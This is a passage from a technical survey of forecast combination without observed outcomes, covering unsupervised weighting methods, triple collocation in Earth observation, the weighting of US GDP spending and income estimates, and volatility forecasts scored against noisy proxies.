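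They estimate μ by the first principal component of the forecasts, which gives the relative weights. The component has no natural scale, so they regress past outcomes on it, which means using outcomes to estimate one number instead of m. In the example, if the target were a, the regression would give f₁ and f₂ weights of 0.4 each. If the target were b, the coefficient would be close to zero, because b is unrelated to f₁ + f₂, and the error variance would be about 1 instead of 1.8. Even this limited use of outcomes prevents the worst mistake, although it would still give analyst 3 no weight.

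Chan and colleagues tested the method on simulated forecasts, with 10,000 repetitions for each setting. In one setting, 20 equally good forecasters had a record of 100 periods. The mean squared error of the principal component method was 5.9% above that of μ, compared with 5.0% for equal weights and 30.7% for ordinary regression. In another, 30 forecasters responded to μ weakly and unevenly, with loadings averaging 0.6. The error of the principal component method was then 9.4% above that of μ, compared with 19.2% for equal weights. Across all settings, the principal component method was the most accurate more often than any other.

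But the simulated forecasts came from the factor model, so their remainders were uncorrelated by construction. The method did much worse with real series. Chan and colleagues used 49 statistical methods to forecast 215 monthly US economic series, then combined the forecasts. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the plain average's mean squared error was 23% below that of a simple benchmark model, while the principal component method's was 1% above. Adding a second component usually made the results worse.

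Changes in forecast quality over time seem an unlikely explanation, since the method handled them in the simulations. The paper suggests that the remainders may have been strongly correlated. This is plausible because all 49 methods predicted each series only from its own past, and some occasionally chose the same model and produced identical forecasts.

### Estimating the weights without any outcomes

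Dror and colleagues go further and use no outcomes. They write each forecast as fᵢ = g + hᵢ, where g is the conditional expectation and hᵢ is forecaster i's deviation from it. Their main assumption is that different forecasters' deviations are uncorrelated. Unlike the remainders in the factor model, a deviation may be correlated with g.

Let G be the variance of g. Multiplying out fᵢ and fⱼ and taking averages gives

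Cᵢⱼ = ρᵢ + ρⱼ − G + Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ),

and the assumption makes the last term zero for any two different forecasters. Three forecasters then provide three equations, and solving them for forecaster 1 gives

ρ₁ = (C₁₂ + C₁₃ − C₂₃ + G) / 2.

Everything on the right except G comes from the forecasts. With more than three forecasters, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and least squares gives the best overall fit.

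G measures how predictable the target is, and the covariances between forecasters do not determine it. Raising G by 1 raises every ρᵢ by 0.5 and leaves the fit to those covariances unchanged. This is one reason Dror and colleagues need to know the target's mean and variance, perhaps from earlier observations or physical principles. The mean lets them correct each forecaster's bias, and the variance sets an upper limit on G. They note that without this knowledge, one could shift and rescale all the predictions and their correlations would stay the same.

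They show that if all forecasters are close to g, the column ρ is nearly proportional to the leading eigenvector of C. To choose G, they therefore try values from zero up to the target's variance and keep the one for which ρ is most nearly proportional to that eigenvector.

The last step calculates the weights from the leading eigenvector of C, scaled according to the estimated ρ, and adds the next eigenvector if it explains enough of the variation. Using C⁻¹ρ would be very unstable, because similar forecasts make C almost impossible to invert. The method also drops forecasters whose estimated covariance with the target is very low. If G is below a tenth of the target's variance, the method treats the problem as too difficult and does not combine the forecasts.

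For the three analysts, the equations give ρ₁ = ρ₂ = (1 + G)/2 and ρ₃ = (G − 1)/2. At G = 1, the largest value that the target's variance allows, ρ is (1, 1, 0), which is exactly proportional to the leading eigenvector. The weight formula gives (0.4, 0.4, 0), and the rule for poor forecasters removes analyst 3. These results are correct if the target is a, because the deviations u₁, u₂ and b − a are uncorrelated. If the target is b, the calculation is the same, but analysts 1 and 2 share the deviation a − b. The assumption of uncorrelated deviations then fails, and the method has removed the only analyst who was right.

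### How well it works in practice

Dror and colleagues tested the method on 18 prediction tasks, including flight delays, basketball scores and the output of a power plant. For each task they trained ten algorithms on part of the data and hid the outcomes for the rest. The method rejected one task as too difficult. On the other 17, its mean squared error, rounded to two decimals, was lower than the plain average's on 12, the same on three and higher on two.

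Some of the gains were large. For flights from Baltimore, the method's error was 56% of the target's variance, against 71% for the average and 82% for the median. The best possible linear weights, which require the outcomes, would have achieved 44%. However, seven of the 18 tasks came from the same set of flight records, so the 18 successes are not independent. The researchers also tested the method on 12 outside models' predictions of the concentrations of four proteins in breast cancer cells, and it beat both the average and the median for three of the proteins.

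These tests favour the method because the ten algorithms had been trained on real outcomes of the same kind as the hidden ones, even though the combining step used no outcomes. Most of the algorithms therefore tracked the right target, and what they had in common was mostly true. Forecasters of a quantity that nobody has ever observed have had no such training, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

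### When some forecasters err together

Tenzer and colleagues, who include all four researchers who developed the earlier method, write that the assumption of uncorrelated deviations rarely holds in practice. They allow a few pairs of forecasters to have correlated deviations and look for the explanation of C with the fewest such pairs. They prove that, with at least five forecasters and G known, this explanation is guaranteed to be unique only if fewer than (m − 1)/2 pairs are correlated.

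The limit arises because changing one forecaster's ρ changes that forecaster's covariances with all m − 1 others. If half of those covariances are distorted, a wrong ρ can fit the table with no more correlated pairs than the right one. With ten forecasters, the limit allows at most four correlated pairs out of 45. Four forecasters who share a mistake form six pairs, so the guarantee does not cover them.

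The new version did at least as well as the average or the median on 12 of 17 tasks, and better than the version with uncorrelated deviations on 15. Tenzer and colleagues also tried it on 50 neural networks trained to classify clear images and tested on corrupted ones. Each network was right 50% to 55% of the time, a majority vote was right 58% of the time, and their method 62%.

They also describe a partial check that needs no outcomes, which uses four forecasters and calculates the covariance of f₁ − f₂ with f₃ − f₄. The conditional expectation cancels out of both differences, so the covariance should be zero if all deviations are uncorrelated. In the data sets they show, these covariances clustered around zero.

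If a fourth analyst joins the example and also follows b, the covariance of f₁ − f₃ with f₂ − f₄ is 2. This shows that the panel has split into two camps, but not which camp is following the target. If all four forecasters share one error equally, the check cannot detect it, because the error cancels out of the differences along with the target.

*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers groups of related predictors for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a gene contributes to the risk of autism. Predictors in the same group may be strongly correlated because they use similar data or algorithms, but different groups must be independent given the true answer. The method finds the groups from the correlations and accounts for them in the weights.

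Grouping similar predictors would stop 20 near-copies of one model from counting as 20 separate opinions. The method still requires independence, but between groups instead of individuals. The paper's guarantee that the method will find the right groups also requires more than two groups, because with exactly two, the proven lower limit on the similarity of predictors in the same group falls to zero.

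### Three instruments and no reference

Earth scientists face the same problem with instruments, and many use *triple collocation*. *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (2020) credits the method to Rosema (1993) and Stoffelen (1998). The method takes three sources that measure the same quantity at the same places and times, and estimates each source's error without treating any of them as the truth.

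Write each source as fᵢ = βᵢY + eᵢ, where βᵢ allows for differences in scale, and assume that the errors are uncorrelated with the target and with each other. Then C₁₂ = β₁β₂Var(Y), and the other two covariances have the same form. Multiplying C₁₂ by C₁₃ and dividing by C₂₃ leaves β₁²Var(Y), which is the part of source 1's variance that comes from the target. The rest is error:

error variance of source 1 = C₁₁ − C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃.

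The same formula works for the other two sources with the numbers exchanged. A third indicator of US output growth would allow the same calculation for GDP. Each result is in its source's own units. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021), which follows earlier work by McColl and colleagues, describes taking one source as the reference and calibrating the other two to it.

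To test the formula, suppose the target has a variance of 4, every βᵢ is 1, and the error variances are 1, 2 and 4. If the errors are independent, all three covariances between sources are 4 and the formula recovers the error variances exactly. If the errors of sources 1 and 2 instead have a covariance of 1, C₁₂ rises to 5.

| Source | True error variance | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when sources 1 and 2 share error |
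|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 |

Source 1 now appears to have no error. An analyst who believed this would give it all the weight and expect an error variance of 0, but the actual error variance would be 1. The best weights would be 0.8, 0 and 0.2, with an error variance of 0.8.

Researchers use such estimates to merge satellite measurements of soil moisture. Gruber, Dorigo and colleagues (2017), in *Triple Collocation-Based Merging of Satellite Soil Moisture Retrievals*, combine data from radar instruments, which send out a signal, with data from passive instruments, which record the ground's natural microwave emission. They use a computer model of the land surface as a third source to help estimate the errors of the two satellite sources, and set the weights from those errors. Where triple collocation looks unreliable, they use the significance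 of the correlations to decide whether to keep one satellite source or average both equally.

The European Space Agency also maintains a merged record of soil moisture. *Evolution of the ESA CCI Soil Moisture climate data records* (Gruber, Scanlon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the record covers 1978 to 2018 and has thousands of users. *Accounting for seasonal retrieval errors* (Stradiotti, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) deals with merging satellite data whose errors change with the seasons.

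*Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* advises choosing data sets that were obtained and processed as independently as possible. But complete independence may be unattainable. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* argues that three sources never cover exactly the same range of detail, so we should expect at least two of them to share some error.

In *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a new way of measuring wind from pairs of satellites with the existing US satellite product, using weather balloons as the third source. For one of the infrared bands that track water vapour, they estimated an error of 3.31 metres per second for the new method and 3.76 for the existing product. For a band that mainly tracks clouds, they estimated 4.17 for the new method and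 3.04 for the existing product.

Both satellite products follow the same clouds and moisture, while a balloon measures the wind only along its own path. The two products therefore share an error relative to the balloon. Vandal and colleagues show that the method understates both satellite error variances by the variance of this shared error, and overstates the balloon's by the same amount. Three sources are not enough to estimate the shared variance, because there are four unknowns and only three equations. The balloons' estimated errors, 3.7 to 4.9 metres per second, were well above the error of the instruments they carry, as one would expect if the method attributes the shared error to the balloons.

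The ranking of the two satellite products is still correct, because the method subtracts the same amount from both error variances. The best weights for merging just those two are also still correct, because they depend only on v₁ − c and v₂ − c, the error variances minus the error covariance, which are what the method estimates. But a combination that included the balloons would give them too little weight.

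Shared error matters more when it is between one of the sources to be merged and the third. In the numerical example, suppose the error covariance of 1 is between sources 2 and 3 instead. The formula then gives error variances of 1.8 for source 1 and 1 for source 2, which reverses their true order. Merging sources 1 and 2 with weights based on these estimates gives an error variance of about 0.95, while the right weights would give 0.67. For soil moisture, the danger is therefore that the land surface model shares errors with one type of satellite instrument but not the other.

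Vandal and colleagues excluded ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model, because it already uses both the balloon measurements and the existing satellite winds as inputs. ERA5 differed from the balloons by 3.14 metres per second in the water vapour band, compared with 5.58 for the new satellite method, but its agreement with its own inputs is not independent evidence that it is accurate.

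### An error that everyone shares

Triple collocation cannot detect an error that all three sources share equally. Adding an identical error of variance 10, unrelated to the target, to all three sources in the example with independent errors raises their variances to 15, 16 and 18 and every covariance between them to 14. The formula still gives error variances of 1, 2 and 4, although the true ones are now 11, 12 and 14.

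As long as the weights must sum to one, the best choice is still about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, just as an unforeseen shock leaves Bates and Granger's weights unchanged. But an analyst would underestimate the combination's error variance, reporting 0.57 when it is really 10.57.

If we knew that the target has a variance of 4, we could tell that something was wrong, because the sources would have more variation in common than the target has in total. But we couldn't tell whether the sources shared an error, because three sources that all exaggerated the target's movements by a factor of about 1.87 would produce the same covariances without any common error. In that case, scaling the combined forecast down by nearly half would reduce its error variance to about 0.16. If the sources share an error instead, rescaling can reduce the error variance only to about 2.9, compared with 4 for always forecasting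 the known mean, because it shrinks the target's movements along with the error.

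## US GDP: weighting two estimates of a quantity nobody observes

Triple collocation needs three sources, but the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has only two main estimates of quarterly output growth. One, published as gross domestic product (GDP), adds up spending on final goods and services. The other, gross domestic income, adds up the wages, profits and other incomes earned in production. One person's spending is another person's income, so the two totals would match if the records were perfect.

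The *spending estimate* and the *income estimate* are the two official growth rates of US output, in per cent per year. The target is true output growth, the rate that both would show if records were perfect. With real records, the two estimates differ. In the third quarter of 2007, shortly before a severe recession, the spending estimate was strongly positive and the income estimate was negative.

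### Why revised figures are still estimates

The two totals differ because the records behind them have different gaps, which *Improving GDP Measurement* (Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues, 2011) describes. Wages and salaries, the largest part of the income total, come from tax records that cover almost everyone on a payroll. Most quarterly spending data come from voluntary business surveys. For most of the period since 1947, agencies collected annual data on less than half of consumer spending on services and filled in the rest from less reliable sources. Tax records also have gaps because some people under-report their income.

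The Bureau revises both estimates for years as better data arrive. Nalewaik (2010), in *The Income- and Expenditure-Side Estimates of U.S. Output Growth*, found that the correlation between the two growth rates for 1984 to 2006 fell from 0.90 in the early estimates to 0.60 in the revised ones. If revision had brought both estimates close to the truth, it would also have brought them close to each other. One likely reason for the drop is that the early estimates share source data, so some of their agreement comes from common errors. The Bureau later replaces the shared data on the income side when tax returns come in.

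The two estimates also still share some error after revision. About a quarter of each total consists of identical entries, and the Bureau removes inflation from both with the same price index. Errors in that index shift both growth rates equally, so they cannot explain any gap between the two, as Nalewaik (2010) points out in *Appendices to the Income- and Expenditure-Side Estimates of U.S. Output Growth*.

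### A weight built from two judgements

Aruoba and colleagues treat the two estimates as forecasts of true growth and apply Bates and Granger's method. Write v_E and v_I for the error variances of the spending and income estimates, and λ for the weight on spending, with 1 − λ on income. Let φ be the standard deviation of the spending error divided by that of the income error, and r the correlation between the errors. Then v_E = φ²v_I and the error covariance is rφv_I. Putting these into the two-forecast formula and cancelling v_I gives

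λ = (1 − φr) / (1 + φ² − 2φr).

If φ is 1, the estimates are equally accurate and the weight is one half, whatever the correlation. If φ is above 1, the spending estimate is less accurate and gets a weight of less than one half.

There are no past errors from which to compute φ and r. Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues (2014) note in their slides for a talk, *Improving GDP Measurement*, that they "can't be estimated" in this approach. The 2011 paper instead uses judgement to put φ between 0.75 and 1.45 with 90% confidence, centred on 1.10, and r between 0.30 and 0.60, centred on 0.45.

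The case for a φ above 1 rests partly on the tax records and partly on Nalewaik's statistical evidence. Between 1994 and 2006, when early income growth was one point above early spending growth, later revisions raised the spending estimate by 0.28 to 0.42 points on average. Revisions did not tend to move the income estimate towards the spending estimate. Nalewaik warns that the sample is short, although data going back to 1966 show the same pattern more weakly. By the time Nalewaik updated the evidence in *The Income- and Expenditure-Side Estimates of U.S. Output Growth* (2011), new revisions had moved the spending figures for the 2007–09 downturn closer to the income figures.

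Growth in the income estimate is also more closely correlated than growth in the expenditure estimate with unemployment, surveys of purchasing managers, past share prices and other indicators of the business cycle. Aruoba and colleagues stress that neither estimate uses these indicators as inputs, so shared data cannot explain the correlations. But an income estimate that doubled the size of every boom and slump would correlate with unemployment just as well, so the correlations cannot show whether the estimate exaggerates the cycle.

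Revisions also raise the variance of income growth more than the variance of spending growth. Nalewaik takes this as a sign that revisions add information to the income side, but added noise would explain it equally well. Calibration and measurement error created the same ambiguity in the example with two forecasts.

The Bureau's director at the time, Steven Landefeld, objected that early income estimates rely more on assumed trends and less on data than early spending estimates. Nalewaik replied that this classification was subjective, and that early income growth varied slightly more than early spending growth, although an estimate built from smooth trends should vary less. Given this dispute, a centre of 1.10 is cautious. Aruoba and colleagues considered a range of 0.95 to 1.25, which favours the income side more firmly, but chose a wider one.

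The identical entries, the shared price index and the underground economy, which both estimates probably miss, all imply that the correlation r is well above zero. The upper limit on r comes from the size of the errors that a high correlation would require, given that the observed difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 1.93 points. With φ at 1.10, a correlation of 0.7 would imply error standard deviations of 2.60 points for spending and 2.36 for income. Changes in unemployment explain about half the variance of each estimate, leaving residuals with standard deviations of only 2.95 and 2.81 points. Aruoba and colleagues think it unlikely that nearly all of what remains is error, so they set the upper limit at 0.6.

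These are the weights on the spending estimate for various values within the ranges, with uncorrelated errors for comparison.

| φ | r = 0 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.45 | r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1.45 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The benchmark weight is 0.41. Aruoba and colleagues conclude that the best weights are not radically different from equal weights. That is true near the centre of their ranges but not at the extreme combinations of values, where the weight could be 0.10 or 0.83.

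### What a wrong weight costs

D, the variance of the difference between the two estimates, requires no judgement and is 1.93², or about 3.72. As with any two forecasts, using λ instead of the best weight λ* adds (λ − λ*)² × D to the error variance. At the benchmark, the error variance is 2.42 with a weight of 0.41 and 2.44 with equal weights, compared with 3.69 for the spending estimate alone and 3.05 for the income estimate alone. Either combination therefore removes about a third of the spending estimate's error variance, and choosing 0.41 over equal weights makes almost no difference.

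This flatness depends on λ* being near one half. If φ is 1.45 and r is 0.60, equal weights give an error variance 21% higher than that of the income estimate alone. At the benchmark correlation of 0.45, equal weights beat the income estimate as long as φ is below 1.34.

Knowing D also simplifies what one has to judge. The error variance of the combination is

λv_E + (1 − λ)v_I − λ(1 − λ)D.

With equal weights the last term is D/4, or 0.93. So the plain average has an error variance 0.93 below the average of the two separate error variances, whatever those are. Someone who would otherwise toss a coin to choose an estimate can be sure of that gain without ever seeing true growth. Minimising the same expression gives

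λ* = ½ − (v_E − v_I) / 2D,

so the best weight depends on only one unknown, the difference between the two error variances. At the benchmark that difference is 0.64.

### Equal weights as protection against the worst case

Aruoba and colleagues also give an argument for equal weights that requires no values for φ and r. In their game, an econometrician picks the weight, and a hostile opponent called Nature picks the error variances and the correlation to make the combination as inaccurate as possible. The two variances can add up to at most B. Equal weights minimise the worst possible loss in this game, so they are the *minimax* weights. Similar worst-case reasoning supports some rules for pooling probabilities.

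The worst case is a correlation of 1, because then the errors never offset each other. The largest possible error variance for a weight λ is B × (λ² + (1 − λ)²), which is smallest when λ is one half. Any other weight gives a higher maximum, because more of the error could be in the estimate with the larger weight.

The result is correct, but the cap treats the two estimates alike. Suppose instead that the cap allows an error variance of up to B in the income estimate alone or 1.21B in the spending estimate alone, with mixtures in proportion. The worst case becomes B × (1.21λ² + (1 − λ)²), and the minimax weight on spending falls to 0.45. Setting φ = 1.10 gives the same weight for uncorrelated errors, so the judgement about relative accuracy is now made in choosing the cap instead of φ.

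Nature's winning move, two equally large and perfectly correlated errors, also contradicts the data. It would make the spending and income estimates identical in every quarter, so D would be zero rather than the observed 3.72. If Nature must instead match the observed D and keep the error variances within separate caps, a for spending and b for income, the minimax weight on spending is ½ − (a − b)/2D, provided both caps can bind at once. This is the formula for λ* with caps in place of variances. Equal caps give equal weights, while caps of a = 5 and b = 4 give spending a weight of 0.37.

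One can instead minimise the largest possible shortfall relative to the best weight. Over the judged ranges, λ* lies between 0.10 and 0.83. Since the shortfall grows with the squared distance from λ*, the safest choice is the midpoint, 0.46. This is close to equal weighting only because the judged ranges happen to be nearly symmetric.

### True growth as a hidden process

In a second paper with the same main title, Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues (2013), in *Improving GDP Measurement*, tried to estimate the error variances from the order of the data in time. They assume that true growth g follows

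gₜ = μ(1 − p) + p gₜ₋₁ + a new shock,

where μ is average growth and p is the *persistence*, the share of any deviation from average that carries over to the next quarter. Each official estimate equals gₜ plus an error. An error in one quarter is unrelated to errors and shocks in other quarters, but within a quarter the two errors may be correlated with each other and with the shock to growth.

The correlation with growth matters because the gap between the estimates moves with the business cycle, which would not happen if both errors were unrelated to growth. Let G be the variance of true growth, k_E and k_I the covariances of the two errors with true growth, and c the covariance between the errors. Together with v_E and v_I, that makes six unknowns. The rate at which correlations fade from quarter to quarter gives p, and the data then supply five equations:

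- variance of the spending estimate = G + 2k_E + v_E
- variance of the income estimate = G + 2k_I + v_I
- covariance of the two estimates = G + k_E + k_I + c
- covariance of the spending estimate with either estimate a quarter later = p(G + k_E)
- covariance of the income estimate with either estimate a quarter later = p(G + k_I)

Adding any number to G, v_E, v_I and c and subtracting it from k_E and k_I leaves all five left-hand sides unchanged, so the model isn't identified. The first column of this table uses the 2013 paper's benchmark estimates, and the second shifts them in this way by 2.5.

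| | Benchmark | Shifted version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true growth, G | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| Covariance of spending error with growth | −0.69 | −3.19 |
| Covariance of income error with growth | −0.38 | −2.88 |
| Error variance of spending estimate | 3.90 | 6.40 |
| Error variance of income estimate | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Error covariance | 1.29 | 3.79 |
| Best weight on spending | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Error variance of the combination | 2.05 | 4.55 |

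Even unlimited data on the two estimates could not distinguish these columns. But the best weight is the same in both, because it depends on G + k_E and G + k_I, the covariances of the two estimates with true growth. These are the entries of ρ in the general formula, which normally require outcomes. The model obtains them by using growth in the next quarter in place of the missing outcome, which works if errors do not carry over from one quarter to the next. The estimate that better predicts later growth gets more weight.

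The data cannot determine how accurate the combination is. The missing number also affects the weights when one uses later quarters to improve the estimate for an earlier one, because the covariance of true growth with later estimates depends on G alone.

Even the best weight is hard to estimate. The 2013 paper fits several versions of its model to data from 1960 to 2011. In theory, all versions should imply the same weight, but the central estimates imply 0.29 in the benchmark version and 0.05 in another that fits the data equally well. A long enough record would determine the weight, but this one is too short, so the starting assumptions of the Bayesian estimation affect the result.

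### Fixing the missing number

Aruoba and colleagues propose two solutions. The simpler one is to assume a value for ζ, the variance of true growth divided by the variance of the spending estimate. They consider a value slightly below 1 most natural and choose 0.80. If errors are noise unrelated to growth, the estimate varies more than the truth, so ζ must be below 1. But if the spending estimate is calibrated, like a good forecast that leaves out what nobody yet knows, it varies less than the truth and ζ is above 1. Choosing 0.80 therefore favours the assumption that errors are noise. They also try other values of ζ, and those from 0.75 to 1.15 fit almost equally well, as one would expect when the data contain no information about ζ.

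The second repair adds a third indicator, the quarterly change in unemployment. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, while the spending and income totals come mainly from businesses and tax records, so the errors in unemployment should be unrelated to the errors in those totals. For example, a firm that pays no taxes will be missing from a register of businesses, but its workers can still appear in a household survey. Unemployment figures also don't need to be adjusted for inflation, so errors in the price index don't affect them.

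The calculation starts with h, the response of unemployment to growth, which is found by comparing how earlier GDP estimates predict growth with how they predict changes in unemployment. Next, the covariance of unemployment with GDP estimates one quarter later is divided by p to give the covariance of unemployment with true growth. Subtracting this from the covariance of unemployment with the same quarter's spending estimate leaves its covariance with the spending error. If unemployment is related to that error only through growth, dividing the result by h gives k_E. The model already supplies G + k_E, so subtracting k_E gives G.

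The resulting estimates are closest to those of the two-estimate model when ζ is 0.82, which Aruoba and colleagues regard as support for 0.80. This is useful evidence, since the unemployment data could have favored a different value, but it depends on the assumption that the error in the unemployment equation is unrelated to the errors in the two estimates. If its correlation with both were about −0.25, the same data would fit a ζ of about 0.9. Aruoba and colleagues also concede that unemployment tends to lag behind output and that the error in its equation is more than measurement error. A lag would make that error persist from quarter to quarter, which the model rules out.

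### How persistent is growth?

Besides changing the weights, the model implies that true growth is more persistent than either estimate of it. The correlation between growth in one quarter and the next is 0.33 for the spending estimate and 0.47 for the income estimate. The persistence of true growth is 0.57 in the benchmark model and between 0.53 and 0.62 in every other version. If so, recessions and recoveries would be easier to predict than the published figures suggest.

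This is because random errors add to an estimate's variance without making it a better guide to the next quarter. The benchmark values imply a correlation of 0.57 × (10.5 − 0.69) / 13.0, or 0.43, for the spending estimate, and 0.48 for the income estimate. The income value is very close to the observed figure, but the spending value is some way above it, so the model probably misses something about spending.

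Aruoba and colleagues extract a series for true growth with the *Kalman filter*, which starts from a prediction and corrects it when new data arrive. In the benchmark model, a one-point surprise in the income estimate raises the estimate of true growth by 0.59 points, and a one-point surprise in the spending estimate raises it by 0.23. The extracted series has a correlation of 0.64 from one quarter to the next, which is higher than the estimated persistence of true growth because the method smooths the series by averaging over neighbouring quarters. Its smoothness is therefore not independent evidence that true growth is smooth.

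They also looked for the simple weighted average that comes closest to an extracted series, and found a weight of 0.29 on the spending estimate. Because they chose this weight to match the extracted series, it is only as informative about true growth as the model is.

GDP data cannot test several of the assumptions behind this analysis. One is that neither estimate is biased. Both have averaged about 3.0% growth, but if the underground economy grew faster than the rest, both would be too low by a similar amount. Another is that the estimates share no persistent error. If both contained the same slow-moving error, with the same persistence as true growth, the model would count it as part of true growth. GDP data also cannot test the value of ζ or the independence of the unemployment errors. They can partly test the simple form of the hidden process, since it limits how correlations may fade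 over time, but a good fit would not show that the process is true output.

### What repeated revisions add

*Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2018) uses the revisions instead of a judgement about ζ. They divide each error into *noise*, which is unrelated to true growth, and *news*, which is information that the Bureau did not yet have and is unrelated to the published figure. They assume that noise in one release is unrelated to noise in the next, while errors from missing news shrink with each release. With one release of each estimate, their model has six parameters and only five equations. With two releases it has ten parameters and 14 equations, and with four it has 18 parameters and 44 equations.

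The results contradict the 2013 paper. For 2003 to 2014, the weights on the spending releases add up to about 0.66 and those on the income releases to 0.39. If all errors are news, 98% of the weight goes to the last spending release. The sample contains only 47 quarters. The method assumes that the missing news in the two series is unrelated. It also assumes that noise differs from one release to the next, so it can count an error that the Bureau never corrects as part of true GDP, and having more equations than unknowns does not prevent this.

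Equal weights look better given this disagreement. When the weights are scaled to sum to one, the weight on spending is about 0.63 in the newer study and 0.29 in the older one. With D at about 3.7, using 0.29 when 0.63 is right adds 0.43 to the error variance. Equal weights add only 0.06 if the newer study is right and 0.16 if the older one is.

### Growth over a quarter and growth over eight years

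The best weights also depend on the period over which one measures growth. Almuzara, Fiorentini and Sentana (2022), in *Aggregate Output Measurements*, point out that the levels of the two totals have stayed within 3% of each other for about 70 years. Models with unrelated errors in each quarter's growth cannot easily explain that. Unrelated quarterly differences with a standard deviation of 1.93 points at an annual rate, or about 0.48 points per quarter, would typically drive the levels about 8% apart over 280 quarters.

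They therefore assume that errors in the levels fade, so that both totals follow the same long-run trend. This assumption has little effect on the estimates of quarterly growth. Estimated persistence is still about 0.5, and the average confidence interval shrinks from 3.5 points to 3.0. For average growth over eight years, the interval shrinks from 1 point to 0.2. Errors in the level of spending seem to disappear within a quarter, while errors in the level of income last for years, so the estimates of long-run growth closely follow the spending data. An analyst could reasonably rely more on income for growth in the latest quarter and more on spending for growth over a decade.

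The narrow intervals depend on the model's assumption that the errors in the two totals are unrelated to each other and to growth, although a quarter of the entries are identical in both and the gap between them moves with the business cycle. An error in the shared price index could accumulate for decades without making the two levels diverge, and the intervals would not account for it.

In *GDP Solera*, Almuzara, Amengual and colleagues (2023) apply the common trend to successive releases. They find that revised spending estimates become more precise and deserve more weight, while revised income estimates do not, although early releases keep some influence. Their model also allows for changes in the definition of GDP, such as the Bureau's 2013 decision to count research and development as investment, which raised US GDP by more than 2%. It treats true output before and after such a change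 as separate but closely related quantities. A forecast made under the old definition had a different target, so the increase caused by the new definition is not a forecast error.

### The weights in official use

The Philadelphia Fed's *GDPplus* applies the 2013 model, and the bank updates the series as the Bureau publishes new data. Jacobs and colleagues show that past values of GDPplus also change, so it is itself an estimate with several releases.

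Statistical agencies have mostly preferred simpler methods. Australia calculates output from spending, income and production, and its headline figure is the plain average of the three. Many European countries reconcile their sources before publishing one number, which lies between the separate estimates. In the United States the spending estimate is still the headline figure, but since 2015 the Bureau has also published the plain average of the spending and income estimates, which can be calculated without values for φ, r or ζ.

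## Financial volatility: choosing weights against a noisy stand-in

Banks and investors forecast the *volatility* of share prices, meaning how much the prices are likely to move, because it affects how much they could lose. The target is the variance of a share's return (the percentage change in its price) on a given day. Like true GDP growth, this variance is never observed. Each day produces only one return, and we can learn little about the spread of a distribution from one draw.

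The day's prices do provide proxies, such as the squared return. The average daily return is close to zero, so the variance is the expected squared return. The squared return therefore equals the variance plus noise that averages zero, but the noise is large. On a day with a variance of 4, the return might be 0.5% or −3%, which gives a squared return of 0.25 or 9.

*Realised variance*, the sum of squared returns over m short intervals of the day, is more precise than the squared daily return. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007; final version 2011) compares their noise when returns are normal and their variance is constant during the day. If the day's true variance is Y, the noise in the squared daily return has a variance of 2Y², and the noise in realised variance has a variance of 2Y²/m. With five-minute intervals, m is 78 for a trading day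 in New York.

### Why the noise leaves the best weights unchanged

Write P = Y + η for the proxy, where η is the noise, and f for any weighted sum of the forecasts. Assume that η averages zero whatever the forecasts are. Multiplying out the squared error against the proxy gives

E(P − f)² = E(Y − f)² + 2E(ηY) + E(η²) − 2E(ηf).

Since f depends only on the forecasts, η averages zero at every value of f, and the last term is zero. What remains is

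E(P − f)² = E(Y − f)² + a constant,

where the constant is 2E(ηY) + E(η²). It contains no weights, so the weights that minimise the expected squared error against the proxy also minimise it against the target. The recovery criterion therefore still works although nobody observes the target.

The earlier example shows how much the noise matters. Its two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 3 and best weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the true variance Y has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. The average of Y² is then 30, so the noise in the squared return has a variance of 60. The last column applies the rule from the economic surveys for when estimated weights start to beat equal ones. It assumes that the forecast errors are normal, independent of the true variance, and independent from day to day.

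| Scored against | Expected squared error, best weights | Expected squared error, equal weights | Approximate days of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 0.75 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Realised variance from 78 returns | 1.52 | 1.77 | 6 |
| Squared return | 60.75 | 61.00 | 243 |

The best weights reduce the expected squared error by 0.25 in every row, but with squared returns it takes about a year of trading to estimate those weights well enough to benefit. The noise also hides how accurate the combined forecast is. An analyst who sees an average squared error of 60.75 can't tell that the forecast's error variance is only 0.75 without knowing how noisy the proxy is.

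### Ordinary outcomes are proxies too

The same proof applies to the conditional expectation, the best possible forecast, which Chan, Stock and Watson treated as a hidden factor. The outcome is a proxy for it, and the noise is the unforeseeable part of the outcome. This noise averages zero whatever the forecasts are, because otherwise the forecasts could be used to improve on the conditional expectation. Weights that minimise expected squared error against outcomes therefore also bring the combined forecast as close as possible to the conditional expectation.

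A volatility forecast can target either the variance that a fully informed person would expect before trading starts or the variance that prevails during the day, and neither is observed. The second equals the first plus a surprise, so an unbiased realised variance is a proxy for both, and the best weights are the same for either target.

For GDP, the proof requires that forecasters cannot predict the error in the published figure. The error may still be correlated with the target, since E(ηY) is part of the constant. Errors caused by information the statistical agency lacked therefore do no harm, as long as the forecasters lacked it too. Errors would do harm if the forecasters had learned how the agency fills gaps in its data and adjusted their forecasts accordingly.

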